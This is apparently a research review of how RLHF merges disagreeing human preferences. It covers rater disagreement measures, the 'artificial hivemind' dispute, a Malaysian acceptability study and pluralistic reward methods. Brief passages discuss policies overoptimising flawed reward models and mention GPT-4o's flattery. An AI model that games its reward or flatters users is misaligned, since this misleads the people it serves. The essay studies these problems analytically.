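opposition = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

Low, middle and high are the shares of raters who chose ratings in each part of the scale. On a five-point scale, the bottom two ratings count as low and the top two as high. The index runs from 0 to 1.

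| Ratings | Average | Entropy (nats) | Opposition index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half give 3, half give 4 | 3.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half give 1, half give 5 | 3 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Equal shares give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The first two rows have the same entropy, even though people nearly agree in the first and disagree almost as much as possible in the second. Zhang and Çöltekin studied offensive language, where such splits occur. One tweet joked that Donald Trump would enjoy April Fools' Day because fake news is acceptable then. Three of its six raters called it offensive and three called it inoffensive. The models that Zhang and Çöltekin trained to predict disagreement from an item's text often underestimated strong opposition, and reward models that try to predict a spread of ratings may do the same.

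### Average ratings as the target

Jiang and colleagues used the average rating as their standard even for contested responses. They reasoned that when people favour different answers but the average ratings are similar, reward models should treat the answers as equally valid. But a response that everyone finds mediocre can have the same average as one that half the raters love and half hate.

The study therefore measures only the estimation gap, but one could also use its data to examine the aggregation gap by checking how closely each person's rating matches the average of the other 24. That average is close to the best prediction any single score could give. If it matched individuals well, a better reward model would solve most of the problem, but if not, even a perfect one would often be wrong about the person it was serving.

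### Scored but not optimised

Jiang and colleagues used these reward models only to score existing text. They didn't train a policy against the models or use them to select responses, so the study can't show overoptimisation.

A reward model that correlates only weakly with human ratings can still improve responses somewhat. Suppose it picks the best of 15 responses to each prompt, and that its scores and the average human ratings are normally distributed. With a perfect reward model, the chosen response would be 1.74 standard deviations better than average. With a correlation of 0.20, as in the paired judgments, it would be 0.35 standard deviations better.

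Each prompt already has 15 rated responses, so one could check each reward model directly by taking the response it scores highest and seeing how people rated it. This would be best-of-15 with human judges and would require no new ratings. It would differ from ordinary best-of-n because Jiang and colleagues took one response from each cluster. This makes the most common kinds of answer rarer in the sample than in normal output, and unusual answers more frequent.

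### The river of time

The paper is better known for a separate claim, that language models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. It won a Best Paper Award at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from each of 25 models and measured similarity by comparing embeddings, numerical representations of a text's meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a question was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses. Their metaphors for time, for example, seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

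Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that the baseline for this claim was too weak. Jiang and colleagues had compared their figures with the similarity between responses to different questions, which is only about 0.1. But any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers expressing different ideas typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs were above 0.8.

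Some of the effect remained under this stricter comparison. Response pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

The original responses do not support the claim of two clusters. Among 2,150 of them, 90% used the river metaphor, 3% used weaving, and the rest used many other comparisons. The models do concentrate heavily on one idea, though time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

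In a revised version of the paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters as "two visually prominent regions" in a two-dimensional picture, and say that the comparison with unrelated responses is not a matched baseline. They also softened their conclusion about remedies. After a sampling method meant to increase variety made little difference, they had written that the problem needed solutions in training. They now call changes to both sampling and training important parts of the solution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt increased measured variety, but they did not check whether the answers stayed as good.

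This critique doesn't affect the rating results, because Schaeffer and colleagues reused model responses to the same 50 prompts but did not examine the human ratings or how well reward models predicted them.

Neither paper shows whether optimising a single reward caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, and it could also be shared training data. The models may not even be less varied than people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. If 90% of people would also make that comparison, the models may only be copying them, but if 60% would, the models have exaggerated a majority preference, much as the theory predicts for strong optimisation. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

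## Several acceptable answers to one question: a study in Malaysia

People who disagree about which answer is best may still be happy with either one. In the 60–40 example, four people out of ten prefer B, but we don't know whether they would find A unacceptable or only slightly worse. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each answer to a question was acceptable, not which was best. For 79% of the questions, a majority accepted at least two of the three answers. Chua and colleagues argue that rewarding a single winner discards answers that are valid from different cultural points of view. The study shows that people often accept several answers, but chance would produce almost the same 79% even if there were no cultural differences.

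The paper uses the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya became independent from Britain in 1957, but Malaysia itself dates from 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Many people in Sabah and Sarawak object to treating 1957 as the start of their country, and Malaysia now celebrates both anniversaries as public holidays. If most raters choose 1957 as the best answer, a method that keeps only the winner will discard 1963. But a single answer that gives and explains both dates might well win, so rewarding one best answer doesn't have to exclude either view.

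### Three answers and three raters

The team collected nearly 700,000 posts and remarks from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts to find questions that matter locally. A language model then wrote prompts about the recurring topics, which included religion, language, working conditions and privacy. Three models, one of them the model that wrote the prompts, answered each prompt, with instructions to agree, disagree or stay diplomatic. The models didn't always comply, and on sensitive topics their answers sometimes converged on cautious positions.

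Each prompt went to three participants chosen at random. They marked every answer as acceptable or not in the Malaysian context and wrote a short reason. Chua and colleagues told them "There is no single correct answer" and let them accept any number of answers, including none. After the team removed incoherent prompts and incomplete responses, 107 prompts and 963 ratings remained. Nine of the 20 participants were Chinese, five Malay, two Indian and four from indigenous groups in East Malaysia. The team doesn't present them as a representative sample.

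Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated (65%). They accepted more than one answer to the same prompt 70% of the time. For 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had the support of two or more raters.

If the three raters had each been forced to pick one answer, the share of prompts with several majority-supported answers would have been zero, whatever the raters thought. A majority of three raters is two votes, so two answers with majority support would need at least four votes, and the raters would have cast only three. This is a good argument against reading a forced choice as a rejection of the other answers.

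### What chance would produce

Chua and colleagues report no chance baseline, but their totals are enough to calculate one. Suppose every rater accepts every answer with probability p = 625/963, or 0.649, independently of the question and of all the other ratings. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer is

q = 3p² − 2p³ = 0.717

Applying the same formula to the three answers gives the chance that at least two of them win a majority:

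3q² − 2q³ = 0.805

| Outcome | Independent acceptances | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three answers accepted by a majority | 80.5% of prompts | 79.4% |
| One answer accepted by a majority | 17.2% of prompts | 19.6% |
| No answer accepted by a majority | 2.3% of prompts | 0.9% |
| Two or three answers accepted by all three raters | 18.3% of prompts | 21.5% |
| A participant accepts more than one answer | 71.7% of the time | 70.1% |

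With 107 prompts, the standard error of the first figure is about four percentage points, so the observed 79.4% is unsurprising. It follows almost entirely from the rate at which people accepted answers. If that rate were 50%, the same calculation would give 50% of prompts, and at 80% it would give 97%.

Participants could have produced this match without choosing at random. If 90% of people would accept half of the answers and 40% would accept the other half, the overall acceptance rate would still be 65%, and 73% of prompts would have two or more majority-accepted answers. Cultural division could also produce a high percentage. Suppose everyone accepts C, half the population accepts A but not B, and the other half accepts B but not A. Any three raters would then give a majority to C and to either A or B, so every prompt would have two majority-accepted answers. A high percentage is compatible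 with indifference, differences in quality and cultural division, so it isn't evidence for any one of them.

Chua and colleagues suggest that 79% is probably a lower bound, because random assignment sent some regional or ethnic questions to people without the relevant background. But these people could also accept answers that people with that background would reject, so the true figure could be lower.

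For all 85 of these prompts, at least two of the three raters accepted each of the two answers, so at least one rater must have accepted both. This overlap limits how divided the raters can be, and it means that fewer people will find a policy's single answer unacceptable than a forced choice would suggest.

### Why answer A appeared to win

Chua and colleagues also simulated a single-winner rule by selecting only the answer with the most acceptances for each prompt. Answer A appeared far ahead under this rule, but it had no lead when they counted every answer that a majority had accepted.

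| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances, out of 321 | 212 | 220 | 193 |
| Prompts on which a majority accepted it | 79 | 80 | 73 |
| Prompts won, as reported | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Expected wins, ties going to the earliest letter | 58 | 35 | 14 |
| Expected wins, ties broken at random | 37 | 41 | 29 |

B had more acceptances than A but won far fewer prompts, probably because of how the analysis handled ties. On 44 of the 107 prompts, two or three answers tied for first place. The paper calls the choice between them arbitrary and doesn't give its rule, but common software functions return the first of several equal values. The last two rows show the expected wins, calculated from each answer's own acceptance rate and assuming that acceptances are independent. These match the reported wins almost exactly if ties go to the earliest letter, but if ties are settled at random, B wins the most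 prompts and C's wins double.

A's lead therefore seems to come mostly from its place in the alphabet. Alphabetical order also seems to inflate the share of C's acceptances that the single-winner rule discards, which is 80% here but would be expected to be about 62% with random tie-breaking.

Participants had accepted the winning answer to a prompt they rated in 286 of 321 cases (89%). This rate is too optimistic for new people, because the same votes chose the winners. If acceptances were independent, selection alone would produce a rate of about 87%, even though a new rater would accept the winner only about two thirds of the time. A fairer test would choose each winner using two raters and check it against the third, which the existing data would allow.

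### A reward doesn't have to pick a winner

Chua and colleagues prove that if a question has several valid answers, selecting one can't preserve them all. This is true by definition, but training on a single reward is not the same as selecting one answer, because a reward model can give two answers the same score. On the 44 tied prompts, a reward equal to the share of raters who accepted each answer would do this. Strong optimisation would still amplify any small difference between two scores, and equal scores wouldn't show whether the same people had accepted both answers. Chua and colleagues trained no reward model or policy, and they describe the study as a diagnosis of the step before training.

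Common ways of handling comparison data also discard some of the evidence that two answers are equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that the median tie rate on Chatbot Arena is 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models and 21.1% when the two models are closely matched. In MultiPref, a dataset with four judgments per comparison, about 26% of judgments are ties, and *ResponseRank* (2025) ignores them in training and evaluation. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side but discards pairs that come out exactly even.

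A reward model can account for ties and still give each answer a single score. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. In a standard form of that model, A wins with probability σ(Δ − ln θ) and B with probability σ(−Δ − ln θ), where Δ is A's score minus B's and θ sets how common ties are. The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With θ = 2 and equal scores, the three outcomes each have probability one third. But a tie can mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. Acceptability ratings distinguish these cases, and the Malaysian participants rejected all three answers only six times out of 321.

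Acceptability ratings have a weakness of their own because some people are stricter than others. The participants' averages ranged from 1.33 to 2.69 accepted answers per prompt. If all 20 had been equally lenient and had rated 16 prompts each, chance would typically have produced a range of about 1.6 to 2.3. Some of the variation therefore probably reflects strictness rather than cultural outlook. Comparisons avoid much of this problem because a strict rater and a lenient one can still put two answers in the same order. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetic quality, found that annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs than when they rated them one at a time. When they rated items one at a time, the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators.

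People can agree fairly well on which answers are acceptable when the question is clear. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two annotators each selected all the replies they found acceptable in 400 situations. They agreed on 87.7% of individual replies and chose exactly the same set 62% of the time. If two annotators accepted answers independently at the rate seen in the Malaysian study, they would agree on only 54% of individual answers. Chua and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed on individual answers, which would be much more informative than the number of majorities.

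### What the written reasons add

The participants' reasons are the best evidence that they did not accept answers indiscriminately. For a prompt about expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations and gave realistic options. For a prompt about a village proverb, the winning answer gave practical cultural advice, and two raters accepted another that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not a personal insult.

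These are sensible reasons for liking more than one answer, but only the proverb clearly depends on local knowledge, and even there the two answers could complement each other. Balance and realistic advice would appeal to people almost anywhere. The paper gives four such examples, which it calls illustrative. It doesn't count how many reasons refer to culture, religion or region, or compare the reasons that different groups gave.

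The answers may not have differed enough to reveal opposing viewpoints. When members of the team labelled the answers' stances, they used "pluralist" 404 times, "pragmatist" 310 times and "institutionalist" 176 times, but no other label more than 15 times. They didn't reconcile their labels, so these counts are only a rough guide. Still, someone who accepts both a pluralist answer and a pragmatist one may see them as two reasonable versions of the same moderate advice.

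Chua and colleagues offer one numerical check against indiscriminate acceptance, but its results don't rule it out. For each participant, they calculated the share of accepted answers that also had majority support. This share ranged from 71% to 100% and showed no clear relationship with how many answers the person accepted (r = −0.09). Random acceptance would give the same pattern, because an answer accepted by one participant needs only one more acceptance from the other two raters to have a majority. At a 65% acceptance rate, the chance of that is 1 − 0.35², or 88%, however many answers the participant accepts.

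A fluent written reason is weak evidence that its author held a settled view. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people chose between two chatbot answers and then explained their choice, but on some trials the page secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of the swaps. One person praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Some explanations did match the original choice, so written reasons aren't worthless.

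One way to test annotators' reasons is to have people judge them later. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one sentence followed from another and explain each label. At least a month later, the annotators reviewed all the explanations without seeing who had written them. They approved 89% of their own, and a majority of the other three annotators approved 83%. The average number of different labels per item was 1.76 at first, 1.50 after removing labels whose annotators no longer approved any of their own explanations, and 1.28 when the other annotators had to approve. Much of the apparent variety was error, but some remained. Peer review would need more care in Malaysia, where most annotators might reject a minority's reason because they don't share the minority's experience.

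Repeating the original question is simpler. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion, and recommends checking whether their answers stay the same. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who compared the same answers in two sessions preferred the same one 68% of the time, but 59% of the time if they had first called it "slightly" better. The Malaysian participants rated each answer once, so nobody knows how many of their acceptances would change on a second reading.

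Some disagreements in Malaysia follow regional and ethnic lines. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 youth survey in which 49% supported keeping special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians favoured equal treatment. To test whether these divisions affect what people accept from a chatbot, researchers would need many raters from each group to judge the same answers, including some that take a clear side. With only three randomly assigned raters per prompt, two acceptances and one rejection could reflect a regional divide or one strict rater.

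## Training that keeps disagreement in the reward

If merging people's preferences into one score makes a policy neglect some of those preferences, training that keeps them separate should help. Researchers have tried giving each group its own reward, predicting a spread of ratings for each answer, matching the share of people who hold each opinion, and learning a reward for each person. They report improvements in most of these experiments, but many of the experiments used a language model or a program to simulate the people who disagree.

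### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward can't fit groups with different preferences, however much data it learns from. They assumed that a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, then compared the weights that fit everyone's pooled choices with the weights that fit one group's choices. The distance between the two is at least

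ε(1 − η) / 4D

where η is the group's share of the raters and D is a limit on the size of the features. With two groups and one pair of answers, ε is the difference between the groups' chances of choosing A. In the 60–40 example ε is 1, so the bound is 0.4/4D for the majority and 0.6/4D for the minority. From this they derived a minimum loss for each group when a policy trains on the pooled reward. The minimum rises as a group gets smaller or its tastes get more distinctive.

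Even with separate rewards, a policy that doesn't know who is asking can't tailor its answers to each person, so someone has to decide whose reward counts. The team maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Their method starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, before each policy update, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the policy on that group's reward.

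Suppose each person in the 60–40 example gets a reward of 1 for their preferred answer and 0 for the other. If the policy gives A with probability q, the majority's average reward is q and the minority's is 1 − q. The lower of these averages is highest when q is 50%, so everyone gets their preferred answer half the time. Compared with ordinary training at β = 0.1, the minority's chance of getting their preferred answer rises from 1.7% to 50%, but a random person's chance falls from 59.7% to 50%.

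The rule also has to compare one group's reward with another's, but people's choices between answers don't show how the two compare. Adding a point to all of the minority's rewards changes none of their predicted choices, but it makes the majority worst off whatever the policy does, so the policy would always give A. Careless raters could also stall training, because a cluster of people who answer at random has a nearly flat reward that no policy can raise. If that reward is also the lowest, training has nothing to improve, and the other groups lose out.

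Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters. In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the raters wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Training on a merged reward produced positive but long text, while their method produced text that was positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 played raters from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a merged reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second group's with 70.4%. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy rose to 71.6% for the first group and fell to 42% for the second. Overall accuracy, weighted by group size, was about 69% in both cases, so it would not have revealed the drop for the second group.

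The team then trained 7-billion-parameter policies and used GPT-4 to estimate how often each group would prefer the policies' answers to the original model's. These rates are averages over three datasets.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Two rewards, worst-off group protected | 56.6% | 57.2% |

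The two rewards appear to have learned from equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. The new method did better in all six comparisons, but by small margins and with only 50 test prompts. Most of the second group's improvement over the top row came from balancing the raters. This needs no new training method, but it requires knowing who belongs to which group.

### Predicting a spread of ratings

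A reward model can also preserve disagreement by producing several rewards for the same response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. A language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. A small network then starts from random noise and uses these numbers to remove the noise in ten steps, leaving a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 rewards, which may form several clusters.

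They compared these clusters with a public dataset in which several people had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4.

| Human ratings | Responses with several predicted clusters |
|---|---|
| No more than one point apart | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% |
| Both low and high | 63.2% |

Raters disagree more often when the model predicts several clusters, but the prediction is a weak signal. Ratings were at least two points apart for 43.5% of all responses, and the figures in the table imply that this rises only to 53% among responses with several predicted clusters. A wide predicted spread can also mean that the model's prediction is uncertain, even if people would all agree.

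The predicted distributions were still closer to the real ones than those of a baseline that predicts the same distribution for every response. On average, the ratings would have had to move 0.80 points to match the prediction, compared with 1.03 points for the baseline. For correctness ratings, the baseline did slightly better on two of the three measures of distance.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes a similar approach with a fixed scale. Its model predicts the probability of each rating for an answer, and the chance that one answer beats another is the chance that its rating is higher. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the probability distribution of quality has the same single-peaked shape for every answer. The new model can represent two opposing camps, but its benchmark scores measure how accurately it picks the better answer, not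 whether it captures such divisions. It also learns mainly from pairwise choices. When these are anonymous, they don't show whether people disagree with one another or individuals waver, so any camps the model predicts from them could be an accident of the fit.

A more modest goal is to predict only the share of people who prefer an answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judge models with the reward

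1 − (p − y)²

where p is the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer B, and y is 1 if the rater did and 0 if not. The true share earns the most. If 60% of people prefer B, predicting 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while predicting 1 earns 0.60.

With a budget of 50,000 labels, one label on each of 50,000 pairs gave a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs. The training methods differed too, so the spread of labels may not explain all of the gain. The labels came from Google's Gemini playing different personas. One of the trained judges picked the same answer as human annotators 73% of the time, but this check did not test whether it can predict how people would split between the two answers.

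In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) changed a reward model's loss so that the preferred answer had to outscore the other by more when ten votes from a language model were unanimous, and by less when they were split. To test the model, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. With the new loss, the model's correlation with these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose questions had several right answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the other 44. This increase could easily be due to chance, and three people's guesses about how others would vote are a poor substitute for polling them.

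All these methods face a more basic limit, because standard policy training needs one number per response. An accurate Bradley–Terry model already predicts the 60–40 split, and the minority loses out only when training amplifies it. Wang and colleagues used their model to train a policy that scored 74.8 on the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 71.5 for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model that had learned from the same data. But they usually average their model's 32 rewards to get one number, which combines the two camps into a single score again.

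### Matching the shares of opinion

Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues changed what training does with the score. The KL penalty has two effects. It favours answers that the reference policy gives often, and it rewards variety. Slocum and colleagues' method, soft preference learning, gives each effect its own weight and maximises

E[r] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, −E[ln π], which measures variety, and H(π, π₀) is −E[ln π₀], which is large when the policy gives answers that are rare under the reference policy. When a share p of people prefer A to B, the solution is

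odds of A = (reference odds of A)^(β/α) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary training. With α = 1, the policy no longer amplifies the majority. Xiao and colleagues' basic method, preference matching, is equivalent to setting α = 1 and β = 0, which removes the reference policy's influence. The table shows how often each method gives A when 60% of people prefer it.

| Method | Reference gives A 50% of the time | Reference gives A 1% of the time |
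|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, β = 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary training, β = 0.1 | 98.3% | 36.8% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 60% | 48.6% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 60% |

But the reference policy also keeps the text readable. Nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible answers, so even a tiny probability for each nonsensical string adds up. Xiao and colleagues therefore reward variety only among responses to which the reference policy gives at least some minimum probability, and keep the usual KL penalty for the rest.

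With this version, the average divergence between Llama-2-7B's choices and the reward model's predicted split fell from 2.23 nats to 1.57. The average answer grew from 108 tokens to 254, possibly because the variety term rewards improbable responses and each extra token makes a response less probable. The choices were again compared with the reward model's predictions, not with human judgments.

Slocum and colleagues compared their method with the usual way of adding variety, making each token more random. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairs of measures, which came from GPT-4o-mini, a reward model and formulas. The best results came from values of α between the ordinary setting and 1, because quality fell as α increased. They suspect that noise in the labels is partly responsible for the drop, since a policy that matches the split among raters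 also copies their mistakes.

### A reward for each person

If six people prefer answer A and four prefer B, a model that knows who is asking can give each person the answer they prefer. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on merged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that people with minority tastes could get much better answers without making anyone else's worse. This position paper reports no new experiment, but it cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Gârbacea would freely personalise tone, length and technical level, add safeguards for value-laden topics, and keep facts and safety rules the same for everyone.

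That argument is persuasive for matters of style, where one person's preference doesn't harm anyone else. The practical difficulty is that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance, and hardly any user will supply that many. A system needs fewer if it only has to place each person in a known group. Suppose one group chooses response A 80% of the time on certain questions and another chooses it 20% of the time. Five answers place a person in the right group 94% of the time. If the rates are 60% and 40%, five answers do so only 68% of the time, and 25 answers 85%.

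Personal rewards could also make flattery like GPT-4o's worse. A merged reward includes the reactions of people who dislike flattery, but a personal reward for someone who enjoys it does not. Gârbacea takes manipulation, filter bubbles and locked-in values seriously, but replies that merged training also manipulates people by pushing everyone towards the majority's norms. That reply is fair on matters of taste, but it doesn't answer the worry that a reward learned from a few of one person's reactions may be a poor guide to what that person would want on reflection.

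The direct experiments are small. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 labellers of OpenAI's Reddit summaries into two clusters. A merged reward model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices correctly, and the two cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three results are close to chance, although OpenAI's own reward models had done much better on the same kind of data. These labellers were also unlikely to have opposing tastes, because OpenAI had selected its raters for agreeing with its researchers.

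Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, report a much larger effect. Replacing a merged reward model with separate ones raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. But the 60 raters were simulated, with 20 programmed to prefer short answers, 20 long ones and 20 technical ones. The paper calls one group the majority even though all three were the same size. The merged model was less accurate than random guessing, so almost any change might have helped. The researchers didn't train a policy with either version.

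### A larger trial with human raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial with real raters, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models by direct preference optimisation, using the same toxicity ratings in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing each answer's ratings with the majority verdict.

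This is good evidence against taking a majority vote before training. It is weaker evidence against merging in general, because keeping every rating still means training one policy on everyone's pooled labels. In the 60–40 example, a majority vote would turn the split into 100–0, whereas pooling would at least keep the labels of the four people who disagreed. The amount of data may also matter, since keeping all 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers presumably gave the models about three times as many examples. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the policy represents more points of view.

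The same study trained models on one group's ratings at a time. Toxicity results were 3.4 percentage points better after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness results were 5.0 points better after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.7 points better after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore affects the model, but these differences don't show that one group's judgment is better, because the groups had also disagreed about what counts as emotionally aware.

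Demographic groups are a crude way to divide people. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group and found values from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A separate reward for each group would still combine the judgments of people who often disagree. Narrower groups have fewer members, which makes their preferences harder to estimate.

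Averaging over everyone isn't a safe alternative, because it can hide errors about each group. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the example of two equally sized groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two rates predicts the overall rate of 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that predicting individuals' preferences well doesn't show that a system covers the range of views in a population.

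The table puts the experiments roughly in order of how much they reveal about real people's disagreement.

| Study | Source of preferences | Trained a policy? | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 people | Yes | Toxicity and emotional awareness of answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Public rating datasets | Yes | Repeated human ratings for the reward; benchmarks for the policy |
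| Padmakumar and colleagues | Human comparisons, with model votes added | No | Three people's estimates of opinion |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | 21 paid labellers | No | The same people's held-out choices |
| Slocum and colleagues | Public preference datasets | Yes | Language models and formulas |
| Xiao and colleagues | Public human comparisons | Yes | The reward model's own predictions |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini personas | No, only judges | Mostly Gemini personas |
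| Chakraborty and colleagues | GPT-4 and programmed raters | Yes | GPT-4 and automatic scores |
| Gopinadh and colleagues | 60 programmed raters | No | The programmed raters' choices |

A more decisive trial would train one policy on a merged reward and another on separate rewards, using the same number of labels, then ask new people from each group to judge both. It would also have to report each group's approval separately to show whether keeping disagreement helps the people who disagree. The training setup used by Ali and colleagues comes closest to this design.

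### Effects on overoptimisation

Keeping disagreement in the reward mainly reduces the aggregation gap, and it can widen the estimation gap. If a group with a tenth of the raters gets its own reward, that reward would be trained on only 30,000 of 300,000 comparisons. By Aouad and colleagues' rule that the achievable gain grows with √(log M), the group would lose only about 10% of the gain. A single user with a dozen comparisons would lose much more.

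Chakraborty and colleagues' rule resembles scoring each response by the lowest reward in an ensemble, which reduced overoptimisation in simulations. But their method finds the group with the lowest average reward and then trains on that group's reward alone. If that reward is too high for some odd response, the policy can learn to produce it, and the other groups' rewards won't counteract this until another group has the lowest average.

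Soft preference learning has a mixed effect. Suppose the reward model scores too highly a bizarre response that is a million times rarer than a normal one under the reference policy. The table shows how common the bizarre response becomes relative to the normal one.

| Bizarre response's lead in score | Ordinary training, β = 0.1 | Soft preference learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.000001 | 0.25 |
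| 1 point | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 2 points | 485 | 1.9 |
| 3 points | 11 million | 5.0 |

The gentler method limits the damage from large errors but is much more vulnerable to small ones, because it ties the policy less closely to the reference policy. Ordinary training with β = 1 would keep the ratio below 0.00003 in every row, so anyone who cared only about overoptimisation would choose it, but the trained policy would inherit the reference policy's biases.

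The best evidence of improved resistance to overoptimisation comes from Wang and colleagues, who used their diffusion reward model to choose among up to 32 answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and similar subjects. Accuracy averaged over the five tests kept rising with the number of answers, while with some other reward models it levelled off or fell. However, best-of-32 applies only about 2.5 nats of optimisation, and these tasks have checkable answers, so the result may not carry over to human approval under stronger optimisation.

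They also tried ranking responses by the mean reward minus 0.4 standard deviations, which penalises responses with a wide spread. With 32 answers, this raised accuracy from 57.64% to 57.80%. The same rule would work against minority tastes. If half of people rate a response 4 and half rate it 0, it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so its score is 1.2. A response that everyone rates 1.3 would rank above it.
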